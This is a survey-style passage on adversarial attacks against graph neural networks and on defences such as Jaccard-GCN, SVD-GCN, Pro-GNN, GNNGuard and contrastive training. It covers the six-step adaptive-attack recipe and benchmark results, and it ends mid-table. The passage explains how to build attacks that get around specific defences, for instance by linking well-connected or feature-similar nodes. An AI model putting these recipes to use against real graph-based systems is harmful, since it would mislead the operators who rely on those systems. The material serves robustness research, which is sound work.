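An attacker who sees neither a GNN's parameters nor its predictions can still exploit the fact that GNNs spread information along edges. In 2020, Ma, Ding and Mei studied such an attacker, who chooses a few nodes and changes their features, but cannot choose the nodes with the most edges.

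They used a connection between GNNs and random walks. On average, the influence of one node's features on another node's output in a GCN is roughly proportional to the probability that a random walk from the second node ends at the first. If $M$ is the matrix of probabilities for one step and the model has $L$ layers, the importance of node $w$ is the sum of a column:

$$I_w=\sum_u\big[M^L\big]_{uw}$$

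Suppose a central node has four neighbours with no other edges, and the walk may also stay where it is at each step. For $L=1$, a walk that starts at a neighbour ends at the centre with probability 0.5, and a walk that starts at the centre stays there with probability 0.2. The central node's importance is $4\times0.5+0.2=2.2$, and each neighbour's is 0.7. Calculating these scores requires the edges but no labels, features or queries.

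Changing the most important nodes raised the model's loss considerably but added few errors. Important nodes are often close together and influence the same neighbours. Suppose nodes $a$ and $b$ influence the same ten nodes, and changing either one is enough to misclassify all ten. If an attacker changes both, the second change raises the loss again but adds no errors. A less important node that influences three nodes outside those ten would be a better second choice.

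Ma, Ding and Mei therefore corrected the score. Each time the attacker picks a node, the method discounts the nodes that the pick already influences, avoids nodes close to it, and recalculates the importance of the rest. The corrected score caused more misclassifications than the original. The same problem makes cross-entropy a poor loss for global attacks, but this attacker cannot see the margins and has to estimate from the graph which nodes have already flipped.

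The attacker still needs some general knowledge of the task to know how to change the features. Feature changes are also weaker than edge changes. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier experiments with Nettack needed about 100 feature changes per target to match the effect of five edge changes.

### Comparing the number of queries

Papers count queries in different ways. In EvA, one evaluation returns predictions for the whole test set, while each query in the bandit attack returns the scores of a single target. PEANUT makes only one query, which returns the scores of every node in the graph. The JANUS paper does not report a total number of queries.

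Query counts can also leave out the queries used in training. Wang and colleagues count one query per round for the reinforcement-learning attack, but that attack first has to train a separate network, which takes more queries if the training uses the victim model's outputs. Their comparison with ZOO has a similar problem. They count each round of their own attack as one query, but a round of ZOO takes thousands, so fifty queries wouldn't be enough for ZOO to finish its first round.

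The table gives one representative result for each attack and shows what each attack needs. It can't be used to rank the attacks by strength, because the victim models, datasets and budgets differ.

| Attack | Feedback | Queries | Changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvA, Cora ML | Predicted labels of all test nodes | 512,000 | About 75 edges in total | Accuracy falls from 81.1% to 53.0% |
| Bandit attack, citation networks | Class scores of the target | 50 | Up to 5 edges per target | More than 80% of targets misclassified |
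| Reinforcement learning, same test | Class scores of the target | 50, perhaps without training | Up to 5 edges per target | At most 80% of targets misclassified |
| JANUS, Cora | Probability of the correct class | Not reported | One node and one edge per target | Error rate rises from 19.1% to 60.7% |
| PEANUT, Cora | Class scores of every node | 1 | 135 nodes with weighted edges | Accuracy falls by 41.6 points |
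| Mu and colleagues, COIL | Predicted label of the graph | 1,621 on average | 4.3 edges on average | 91.5% of graphs misclassified |
| Ma, Ding and Mei | None | 0 | Features of a few nodes | More errors than with uncorrected importance scores |

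## Defences that clean the graph or change how neighbours are combined

Attacks on edges usually add many more edges than they delete, and most of the new edges join unlike nodes. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) describes both observations as generally accepted, and several well-known defences are based on them. Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN clean the graph. GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC change how a node combines its neighbours' data, and GRAND changes how the model trains. All seven appeared between 2019 and 2021, mostly with good results against attackers who knew nothing about the defence. In a 2022 NeurIPS paper, Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked all seven with full knowledge of how they worked, and most of the gains disappeared.

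### Jaccard-GCN: deleting edges between unlike nodes

Jaccard-GCN is the method that Zhang and colleagues call JacGCN in their tests of MiBTack. For every edge, it compares the features of the two nodes:

$$J_{uv}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}$$

Here $M_{11}$ counts the features that both nodes have, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those that only one has. The defence deletes every edge whose $J_{uv}$ is at or below a threshold, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

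*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) describes an attacked node that shared at least one feature with each of its original neighbours, so every edge with a feature similarity of zero had been added by the attacker. A model that could learn its own edge weights gave most of these edges low weights, which suggested deleting them as a defence. This defence checks each edge once, so it is fast even on large graphs, but it needs informative features.

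The filter is also easy to avoid, as the MiBTack tests showed. At the 0.03 threshold used there, two 20-word papers pass if they share just two words (2/38, or 0.053), so the attacker only has to find such papers in another class.

### SVD-GCN: keeping only the graph's main patterns

SVD-GCN ignores the features when it cleans the edges. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The defence keeps the $r$ strongest:

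$$A=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top,\qquad A_r=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

The matrix $A_r$ is the closest matrix to $A$ that needs only $r$ patterns. A GCN then trains on $A_r$ instead of $A$.

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, compared graphs before and after Nettack and found that the attack changed mainly the small singular values. They explain this by treating the attacker's changes as a separate matrix. If all $n$ changes touch one target, they form a star, and the largest singular value of a star with $n$ edges is $\sqrt n$. Nettack's usual budget is the target's degree $d_v$ plus two, so the approximation should remove the attack when

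$$\sqrt{d_v+2}<\sigma_r$$

In Citeseer, fewer than 1% of nodes have a degree above 20, so a $\sigma_r$ just above $\sqrt{22}$ (about 4.7) should protect almost every target. In experiments on that graph, the defence lowered Nettack's success rate from 98% to 36%.

The argument depends on the attack forming a pattern of its own. If a new edge fits a pattern that is already strong in the graph, the approximation keeps it. Entezari and colleagues tried to exploit this with an attack called LowBlow, which moves Nettack's changes into the strongest patterns. It fooled the GCN but noticeably altered the degree distribution, and when they corrected the degrees, the changes moved back into the weak patterns. LowBlow also produces fractional weights throughout the matrix, so an attacker couldn't carry it out by adding and removing edges.

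The cleaned matrix also contains a weight for almost every pair of nodes, which makes the method impractical on large graphs. The method can reduce accuracy on unattacked graphs too, as *DefenseVGAE* (2020) reports from its own experiments.

### Pro-GNN: learning a cleaner graph during training

Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN finish cleaning before the model trains, so they can't use what the model learns. Pro-GNN learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ together with the model's parameters. It starts from the attacked graph $A$ and minimises

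$$L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S,X),y\big)+\beta_1\|S-A\|_F^2+\frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2+\beta_3\|S\|_*+\beta_4\|S\|_1$$

The second term keeps $S$ close to the graph the model received. The third penalises edges between nodes with different features. $\|S\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values, so the fourth term favours a graph whose edges mostly follow a few patterns, and the last term favours a graph with few edges. The $\beta$ values set the weight of each term.

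*Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced Pro-GNN, supports these terms with a study of Metattack. The attack quickly raised the rank of the adjacency matrix (the number of linearly independent rows). Removing the attacker's edges lowered the rank faster than removing genuine edges.

Pro-GNN alternates between training the GCN and updating the graph. To update the graph, it takes a gradient step on the first three terms, then subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value and sets any negative results to zero. It shrinks the matrix entries in the same way and clips them to the range from 0 to 1. If the singular values are 5, 2 and 0.3 and the amount is 0.5, they become 4.5, 1.5 and 0. SVD-GCN with $r=2$ would leave 5, 2 and 0, so Pro-GNN also weakens the strong patterns, which may include an attacker's additions. Each graph update requires a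 full decomposition of the matrix.

### GNNGuard: comparing nodes again in every layer

GNNGuard also looks for unlike neighbours, but it repeats the comparison before each layer, using the representations that the model has computed so far. In the code its authors published, the first two steps are

$$s_{vu}=\begin{cases}\cos(h_v,h_u)&\text{if this is at least }0.1\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \gamma_{vu}=\frac{s_{vu}}{\sum_w s_{vw}}$$

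for each neighbour $u$ of $v$. The method then adds a self-loop, takes the exponential of each nonzero weight, and blends the result with the previous layer's weights.

Suppose a node's three neighbours have similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05. GNNGuard drops the third and gives the others weights of 0.67 and 0.33, which become 1.95 and 1.40 after the exponential. The exponential of a weight between 0 and 1 is always between 1 and 2.72, so the remaining neighbours can't differ much in weight, and most of the protection probably comes from deleting edges.

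Zhang and Zitnik (2020) tested GNNGuard against attacks that influence a target indirectly, through changes near it. For one GNN on Cora, the attack lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 41.0%. GNNGuard raised it to 66.5%, compared with 60.5% for RGCN, 52.0% for Jaccard-GCN and 42.5% for SVD-GCN. Accuracy with GNNGuard was still 16 points lower than before the attack, although Zhang and Zitnik write that it can restore performance to levels comparable to training on clean graphs.

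### RGCN: discounting uncertain neighbours

RGCN represents each node by a normal distribution instead of a single vector. Each layer computes a mean $\hat m_u$ and a variance $\hat v_u$ for every node and combines the means as follows:

$$m_v=\sum_u\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}\;\hat m_u\odot e^{-\gamma\hat v_u}$$

The sum runs over $v$ and its neighbours, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the model discounts uncertain values. With $\gamma=1$, an entry with a variance of 0 keeps its full weight and an entry with a variance of 2 keeps 14%. The model also passes the variances along the edges, and it draws the final class scores at random from the last layer's distribution. The variances are meant to absorb the effect of an attack.

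The weakness is that the discount depends on the neighbour $u$ and not on the edge. A paper with ordinary, unambiguous features gets the same discount whether the citation is genuine or added by an attacker. In the first layer, the variances come only from each node's own features, so the edges can't affect them.

### GRAND: training with missing nodes

GRAND, short for graph random neural network, doesn't try to identify suspicious edges. During training, it randomly sets the features of whole nodes to zero, often half of them. It then averages the features over neighbourhoods of increasing size and passes the result to an MLP:

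$$\bar X=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\hat A^k\hat X$$

where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, as in a GCN, and $\hat X$ contains the features that remain. The model can't rely heavily on one neighbour, because that neighbour's features are often missing.

GRAND uses several random copies in each training step. Besides the usual loss on the labelled nodes, it penalises each copy's predictions for differing from a sharpened average of all the copies' predictions. For example, sharpening by squaring and rescaling turns average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes into 0.69 and 0.31. The penalty needs no labels, so every node in the graph contributes to it.

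### Soft-Median-GDC: limiting the effect of outliers

An ordinary GCN takes a weighted sum, so one extreme neighbour can dominate it. A median is much harder to move, but it gives poor gradients for training. Geisler and colleagues therefore built a smooth compromise. For each node, the defence finds the weighted median of its neighbours' representations in every dimension, measures each neighbour's distance $c_u$ from that median, and multiplies the neighbour's usual weight by a factor proportional to

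$$\exp\left(-\frac{c_u}{T\sqrt k}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions. It then rescales the weights to their original total. A small $T$ gives almost all the weight to neighbours close to the median, and a very large one brings back the ordinary sum.

In the toy example, a node and its two neighbours all have feature +1, and an injected neighbour with feature −4 makes the mean negative. The median of the four numbers is 1, so the injected node's distance from the median is 5. With $T=1$, its factor is 0.007, the weighted average is 0.99, and the prediction doesn't change.

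The median gives no such protection against many moderate neighbours. If the attacker adds four existing nodes with feature −1, they outnumber the three values of +1, so the median moves to −1 and the defence starts to discount the genuine neighbours. An ordinary mean also changes sign after four additions. In the toy example, the defence helps against extreme features but doesn't raise the number of edge changes an attacker needs.

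Before training, graph diffusion convolution (GDC) replaces the original edges with weights from a random walk that returns to its starting node with probability 0.15 at each step, and keeps the 64 largest weights for each node. This gives most nodes more neighbours over which to take the median.

### Six steps to an adaptive attack

Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues classified 49 published defences and chose seven to test, mostly the most cited in each category. They classed 11 of the 49 as improving the graph, 20 as improving training and 18 as improving the architecture. They left out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would have to differentiate through the many attacks that each training run contains.

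Many of the surveyed papers had the same flaw. The designers studied the edges that one attack produced, usually Nettack, found a property that separated them from genuine edges, and built a defence around it. They then tested the defence with the same kind of attack. An attacker who knows the property can restrict the search to edges without it. If the defence adds a term to the training loss, the attacker can add the same term to the attack loss.

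Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend six steps for designing an adaptive attack:

1. Work out how the defence functions. SVD-GCN cleans the matrix and then runs an ordinary GCN.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses, using altered graphs made for a similar model or a search that needs no gradients. Nettack does poorly against SVD-GCN because it spends its budget on edges that the approximation removes.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model. They began with FGA, which is weak but needs only one gradient calculation, and moved to stronger attacks later.
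4. Repair the gradients by replacing or removing parts of the defence that make them zero, unstable or extremely large. In SVD-GCN, the decomposition makes them unstable.
5. Use an attack loss that rises as the attack gets closer to success, such as the tanh margin for a global attack.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, including its step size, number of steps and optimiser.

The replacements in the fourth step apply only while the attacker searches. The final test always uses the complete defence.

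### Breaking SVD-GCN

To replace the unstable decomposition, Mujkanovic and colleagues estimate how much of each new edge will survive it. They take the main directions $v_1,\dots,v_r$ that the approximation keeps and compute

$$P=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_kv_k^\top,\qquad W_{ij}=\frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2}$$

The number $P_{ii}$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the main directions can represent a change at node $i$. If $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, the attack uses

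$$(A+\delta A)_r\;\approx\;A_r+\delta A\odot W$$

The attacker calculates $A_r$ and $W$ once, from the clean graph, so the gradient with respect to $\delta A$ never passes through the decomposition.

A small example shows which edges survive. In a graph of two separate stars, each with a central node and nine neighbours that have no other edges, four patterns reproduce the graph exactly. $P_{ii}$ is 1 for each central node and 1/9 for each outer node. An edge between two outer nodes therefore gets a weight of 0.11, while an edge between the two centres gets a weight of 1, and the approximation does keep that edge in full. Attacks on SVD-GCN should therefore add edges between nodes that already have many neighbours, as the strongest attacks found by Mujkanovic and colleagues did.

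They also added the weights to attacks that don't use gradients. The greedy brute-force search, which tests every single-edge change near a target, skips edges with a weight below 0.2. Nettack adds $\log W_{ij}$ to the score of each candidate.

On the larger of the two test graphs, a global attack with a budget of 2% of the edges (about 100) reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24% on the 1,988 test nodes. The undefended GCN was much more accurate than SVD-GCN.

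The first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN. The next table shows how the attackers adapted to the other six defences.

| Defence | What the attacker did during the search |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Ignored edges that the filter would delete |
| Pro-GNN | Left out the singular-value term, attacked several models trained with different random seeds, and started from an attack on a GCN |
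| GNNGuard | Raised a small constant from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ and let gradients reach edges below the similarity threshold |
| RGCN | Attacked the model directly, raising a small constant from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ when differentiating through training |
| GRAND | Used one random copy per training step, fixed the random seed, and started from an attack on Pro-GNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Measured distances to all nodes instead of only neighbours, and started from an attack on a GCN or Pro-GNN |

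The first successful attacks on Pro-GNN worked only when the defender happened to train with the same random seed as the attacker. Choosing one of several models at random in each step of the attack produced changes to the graph that worked for other seeds too.

### Meta-PGD

For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues introduced Meta-PGD, which combines two earlier ideas. It lets edges be partly present, like PGD, and differentiates through the whole training process, like Metattack. Each step is

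$$p\leftarrow\Pi_\Delta\Big(p+\alpha\,\nabla_p\,L_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*(p)}(A\oplus p,X),y\big)\Big)$$

where $\theta^*(p)$ are the parameters that the model learns when it trains on the partly altered graph. At the end, the attack draws 100 sets of whole changes within the budget and keeps the most harmful.

Metattack makes one edge change at a time and keeps it, while Meta-PGD can lower the value of an edge that looked useful earlier. Meta-PGD is often stronger, but it may not converge if it starts from the unaltered graph, so the attacker may start from a graph altered to fool another model. Metattack did much less damage when the simulated training used the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent. With Adam, it was weaker than evasion attacks reused for poisoning.

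### The area under the robustness curve

Mujkanovic and colleagues summarise a model's robustness over many budgets in one number. At each budget they take the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks reached, including attacks with smaller budgets. This gives a curve $c(b)$ that never rises. For global attacks, they calculate the relative area under the curve (RAUC):

$$\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

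Here $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of the MLP baseline, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve falls to that level. Mujkanovic and colleagues then rescale the area so that an MLP scores 0% and a model that never makes a mistake scores 100%.

Suppose the MLP's accuracy is 60% and the largest budget is 15% of the edges. Model A's accuracy falls in a straight line from 84% on the clean graph to 60% at a budget of 6%, and model B's falls in a straight line from 80% to 60% at a budget of 9%. The areas between their accuracy curves and the MLP's accuracy are 72 and 90. A perfect model's area is 600, so A scores 12% and B scores 15%. B scores higher, despite being less accurate on the clean graph, because it loses its advantage over the MLP more slowly.

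For attacks on single nodes, the measure is the ordinary area under the curve, with budgets up to twice each target's degree. The prediction for almost every target changes within that range, so an MLP isn't needed to set the curve's endpoint.

### What the seven defences were worth

The tests used five random splits of each of two citation networks, Citeseer and one that the paper calls "Cora ML". The second network has 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and 1,433 features, the same numbers the Pro-GNN paper gives for Cora, and the largest component of Cora ML is bigger. The results therefore seem to be for Cora and are not directly comparable with results for the larger graph, such as EvA's.

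Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each defence, and an undefended GCN, to be as robust as possible at the same clean accuracy. They then compared adaptive attacks with the usual kind, which are designed on an ordinary GCN. Robustness scores (RAUC) were 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks, and the difference was statistically significant in 85% of cases. This doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 40 points, because the RAUC counts only accuracy above the MLP's.

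Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept clear gains, and only in some settings. Soft-Median-GDC was also the one its designers had attacked directly with gradients, but the new attacks still lowered its score. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora, so a defence that works on one graph may not work as well on another.

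The comparison with the GCN probably overstates how much the defences help. Researchers have refined attacks on GCNs for years, whereas each adaptive attack on a defence was a first attempt. Better attacks could therefore lower the defences' scores more than the GCN's.

The edges that attackers added or deleted help to explain why the filters failed. Successful attacks on Jaccard-GCN joined nodes of the same class about as often as attacks on an ordinary GCN did, so word overlap is a poor test of whether two nodes belong together. Attacks on GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features and deleted more edges than usual, which a similarity filter can't restore. Deletions were also unusually effective against GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. The idea behind SVD-GCN was less general than it seemed, because strong attacks on an undefended GCN could change the large singular values too.

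The models with the highest clean accuracy also tended to have the highest robustness scores, unlike in image classification, where improving one often lowers the other. This is partly due to the metric, since a curve that starts higher has more area under it.

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a cosine-similarity version of Jaccard-GCN on the much larger ogbn-arxiv graph. It gave some protection against changes designed to attack an ordinary GCN, but did slightly worse than no defence under an adaptive PR-BCD attack.

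### A set of altered graphs for quick tests

Designing an adaptive attack takes time, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their experiments. For evasion, a tester trains the defended model on the clean graph and measures its accuracy on the altered ones. For poisoning, the tester trains it on the altered graphs instead. If accuracy on any altered graph falls to the level of an undefended GCN, the defence isn't robust in the worst case, and the tester doesn't need to design a new attack.

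The graphs are useful because attacks often work on more than one model. Attacks designed for Pro-GNN transferred especially well. For poisoning, the stronger of the attacks on RGCN and Pro-GNN was close to the best choice against every model. But in 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for the model being attacked did the most damage.

Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of robustness. If someone invented SVD-GCN today and tested it on the collection without the graphs made for SVD-GCN, it would partly pass, because none of the other attacks concentrates on well-connected nodes in the way that breaks it. A new defence may have a similarly unusual weakness that none of these graphs exploits.

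### Attackers who don't know the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that attacks designed on another model still matter for security because an outsider seldom knows which defence an operator uses. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* studies this more limited attacker. Neither the attacker nor the defender knows the other's model or strategy, and the attacker uses a surrogate model to plan the attack.

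The older defences look much better in this setting. The benchmark attacks 50 nodes at a time, all of which the model classified correctly on the clean graph, and reports the share that the model misclassifies after the attack. The table shows results for the strongest of seven attacks in each case, when the attacker may change one edge per target.

| Dataset and setting | Undefended GCN | GNNGuard |
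|---|---|---|
| Cora, evasion | 32.1% | 8.4% |
| Cora, poisoning | 33.5% | 10.3% |
| Citeseer, evasion | 34.5% | 4.7% |
| Citeseer, poisoning | 36.4% | 6.0% |
| Pubmed, evasion | 35.9% | 6.5% |
| Pubmed, poisoning | 35.6% | 6.5% |

GNNGuard was the best defence on these three graphs, and GRAND was second. Under adaptive attacks, GNNGuard had not kept a clear advantage over a GCN. Both results can hold because filtering out links between dissimilar nodes works until the attacker starts linking similar ones. Such a filter protects an operator only if attackers don't know about it or don't make the effort to adapt, and adapting takes little effort when the defence is as simple as Jaccard-GCN.

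The low error rates also reflect weak attacks. One of the seven attacks is a simple baseline that changes edges to nodes chosen by their degree and features, without gradients or a surrogate. It was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models and in 18 of 45 poisoning tests. If it often beats Nettack and PR-BCD, those attacks must be using much of their budget on changes that the defences remove.

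The benchmark also included PR-BCD run directly on the defended models, and the results differed only marginally from those of the version planned on a surrogate. An attacker might still benefit from knowing the defence, because the benchmark excludes attacks built to get around a defence's central mechanism. Mujkanovic and colleagues also warn that a gradient attack run on a defence without further adjustment may be weak.

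A low error rate can mean that the defence has discarded the graph. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so none of the attacks changed any predictions. The benchmark tests only nodes that the defended model classifies correctly before the attack, so its error rate doesn't include any accuracy lost by deleting the edges. A tester should always report the defended model's clean accuracy too, alongside that of an MLP.

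### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Anyone testing a new defence needs to know what the attacker knew in the experiments. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) still describes most defences as heuristics that work against specific attacks and guarantee nothing about the model's underlying robustness. It also notes that far less work covers attacks on features than on edges.

RUNG was the benchmark's best defence on the two Wikipedia networks, Chameleon and Squirrel. The benchmark reports that RUNG reduced most attacks' error rates to about 2%, but its results show that this is true only for evasion attacks. With one changed edge per target, evasion attacks made RUNG misclassify at most 2.7% of targets in the two graphs, while poisoning attacks made it misclassify between 6% and 21%. These were not adaptive tests, because the attackers didn't know about the defence, as in the early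 results for GNNGuard.

*Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) focuses on nodes of low degree, which existing defences protect less well. The benchmark found a similar gap between nodes in undefended models, where attacks allowed up to five changes fooled the models on only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets. The gap disappeared when Mujkanovic and colleagues set the number of changes allowed in proportion to each target's degree. A defence for low-degree nodes is therefore most useful when attackers can make only a few changes at any node, regardless of its degree.

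*KCES* (2025) presents a defence that needs no training and uses a measure called kernel complexity. A tester can treat any defence that cleans the graph with a fixed rule in the same way as Jaccard-GCN, starting with an adaptive attack limited to changes the rule would leave in place. If that attack does as much damage as an attack on an undefended model, the rule adds no worst-case protection.

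Chen and colleagues showed with HAO, their similarity term, that defences against injected nodes face the same difficulty. *GANI* (2022) reports a milder case, in which the attacker tries to make injected nodes hard to notice. On Cora, Jaccard-GCN's accuracy was 83.6% without an attack, between 81.5% and 82.7% under five earlier attacks, including TDGIA, and 78.4% under GANI.

Newer injection attacks build in similarity to existing nodes from the start. In *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for sacrificing success against undefended models to pass a filter. Their attack, QUGIA, generates features that resemble those of existing nodes, which preserves homophily without a separate term in the loss. Testing an injection defence only against TDGIA or other early attacks is therefore out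 of date, even if the attacker is assumed to know nothing about the defence.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proves for individual predictions that no poisoning attack within a stated limit, including one that injects nodes, can change them. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

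## Contrastive training as a defence

Most of the defences in the previous section learn from labels. Contrastive training teaches a GNN, without labels, to give a node almost the same representation after small changes to the graph. It is mainly used on graphs with few labels, but several groups have also proposed it as a defence, because attacks also make small changes to the graph.

### Two views and one loss

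GRACE, a contrastive method from 2020, is the starting point for most of these defences. In each training step it makes two altered copies of the graph, called views, by deleting random edges and setting random features to zero. An encoder, usually a two-layer GCN, computes a representation of every node in both views. The loss, called InfoNCE, pulls the two representations of one node together and pushes the representations of different nodes apart. For node $i$ it is

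$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,z'_i)/\tau}}{e^{s(z_i,z'_i)/\tau}+\sum_{k\neq i}\left(e^{s(z_i,z_k)/\tau}+e^{s(z_i,z'_k)/\tau}\right)}$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the node's representations in the first and second view, and $s$ is their cosine similarity after a small MLP has transformed both. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Training lowers the average of $\ell_i$ over all nodes, with each view taking its turn as the first.

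Suppose a graph has only two nodes, $i$ and $k$, and the temperature is 0.4. The two representations of $i$ have a similarity of 0.9, and $i$ has a similarity of 0.1 to $k$ in the same view and 0.3 to $k$ in the other. The three exponentials are 9.49, 1.28 and 2.12, so the fraction is 0.74 and the loss is 0.31. If the alterations reduce the similarity between the two representations of $i$ to 0.2, the fraction falls to 0.33 and the loss rises to 1.12. The encoder can lower the loss by becoming less sensitive to those alterations. On Cora, the sum for each node covers 2,707 other nodes in two views, or 5,414 comparisons.

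After this stage, the encoder's parameters stay fixed. A linear classifier then learns the classes from the representations of the labelled nodes.

### Random alterations and worst-case ones

In principle, an encoder trained to ignore small alterations should also ignore an attacker's. If an attack barely changes a node's representation, a linear classifier will seldom change its prediction. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (Guerranti, Yi and colleagues, 2023) notes that contrastive training has made image models more robust. It adds that GraphCL, a 2020 contrastive method whose designers claimed the same benefit for graphs, had been tested against attacks only on synthetic data.

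The weak point is that GRACE's alterations delete edges but never add any, while attackers mostly add them. In the toy example, $v$ and its two neighbours all have feature +1. Deleting an edge leaves the mean at +1, and setting features to zero can shrink the mean but never make it negative. The encoder therefore never trains on a view in which $v$ gains a −1 neighbour.

Adding random edges to the views wouldn't solve the problem, because random changes do little harm. When Guerranti and colleagues flipped 5% of Cora's edges at random, a supervised GCN's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.6%. The PR-BCD attack lowered it to 59.4% with the same budget. An encoder could learn to withstand random changes completely and still have no protection against the further 17-point drop that PR-BCD causes.

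### Choosing the views by gradient

*Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Jovanović, Faber and colleagues, 2021) introduces GROC, a method that uses the gradient of the contrastive loss to choose which edges to change. GROC trains on ten nodes at a time. It masks random features in both views of the graph, then estimates how changing each edge near the ten nodes would affect the loss. It deletes the edges whose removal should raise the loss most and adds the missing edges that should raise it most. The encoder then trains on these harder views.

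An edge has a gradient only if it is in the graph with some weight, so GROC temporarily adds candidate edges with tiny weights. Each candidate joins one of the ten nodes to a node that is near another of the ten but not near the first. This limits the set to about 27,000 candidates on Cora, compared with 3.7 million pairs of nodes in the whole graph.

Jovanović and colleagues tested GROC with Nettack as an evasion attack on 40 nodes: the ten easiest to attack, the ten hardest and twenty random ones. The table gives accuracy on Cora. The clean column covers the whole test set, so only the last three columns are directly comparable.

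| Model | Clean | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised GCN | 81.5% | 66.0% | 39.5% | 26.0% |
| GRACE | 81.6% | 63.0% | 40.0% | 23.5% |
| GRACE, deletions chosen by gradient | 82.4% | 65.5% | 41.0% | 27.5% |
| GROC | 77.0% | 69.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% |

Choosing the deletions by gradient gained 4 points at five changes, and GROC gained another 10. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the added edges, although training in small batches may also have helped. GROC's clean accuracy was 4.6 points below GRACE's, and it took about ten times as long to train. On the other four datasets, GROC beat GRACE by at most 3.5 points at five changes, and on Citeseer it was half a point behind. Nettack planned all these changes on an ordinary GCN, so the test doesn't show how GROC would do against an attacker who knew about it.

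*Learning Robust Representation through Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar change to Deep Graph Infomax (DGI), an older contrastive method, and calls the result GraphACL. DGI averages the node representations into a summary of the graph. It then learns to tell node representations of the real graph from those of a copy with corrupted features, by comparing each with the summary. GraphACL also attacks the graph during training, and matches the nodes of the attacked and unattacked graphs to each other's summaries. The attack is Metattack with the contrastive loss in place of cross-entropy, so it needs no labels.

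Under Metattack with a 5% budget, GraphACL reached 76.0% accuracy on Cora and 70.3% on Citeseer, compared with 73.8% and 64.9% for DGI. But GraphACL was already 1.6 and 3.0 points more accurate on the clean graphs, so more than half of each gain was present without an attack. These figures are for the best of six training strengths, and DGI's results had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.2 points across random seeds. Under Nettack on Cora, GraphACL's gain was 5.5 points after one change and zero after two.

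ARIEL applies the idea to GRACE. It uses PGD to create a third view, $Z_{\text{adv}}$, that raises the contrastive loss as much as a budget allows, and trains on

$$L(Z_1,Z_2)+\lambda\,L(Z_1,Z_{\text{adv}})$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the representations in the two random views and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attacked one. This is a contrastive form of adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked graphs. ARIEL also has a penalty that stabilises training.

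### SP-AGCL: keeping nodes with similar features together

*Similarity Preserving Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning* (In, Yoon and Park, 2023) describes a side effect of training on attacked views. The paper calculates that, in a one-layer linear GCN, the added edge that moves a target node's representation furthest connects it to a node whose features differ greatly from those of its current neighbours. The effect is largest when the target has few neighbours. An attacked view therefore contains many edges between unlike nodes. Training pulls the ordinary representations towards this view, so nodes with similar features drift apart.

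The drift of representations away from node features was measured by listing each node's ten most similar nodes, first by features and then by representation, and calculating how much the lists overlap. Adding attacked views to GRACE improved its accuracy under attack but lowered the overlap at every attack strength tested. This loss matters for a defence because an attacker who changes only edges leaves the features intact.

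The SP-AGCL method adds a view whose edges join each node to the nodes with the most similar features. This view doesn't use the original edges, so a topology attack can't affect it. SP-AGCL also uses gradients of the contrastive loss to make an attacked view, in which it changes features only from 1 to 0. Changing a 0 to a 1 could put together words that rarely occur in the same paper, and the view might then be too far from the real graph to help.

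The next table gives accuracy on Cora at the smallest and largest budgets tested, with each budget expressed as a percentage of the edges. The last row is GRACE with an MLP encoder.

| Model | Clean | Poisoning, 5% | Poisoning, 25% | Evasion, 5% | Evasion, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 82.1% | 78.4% | 51.3% | 78.9% | 51.5% |
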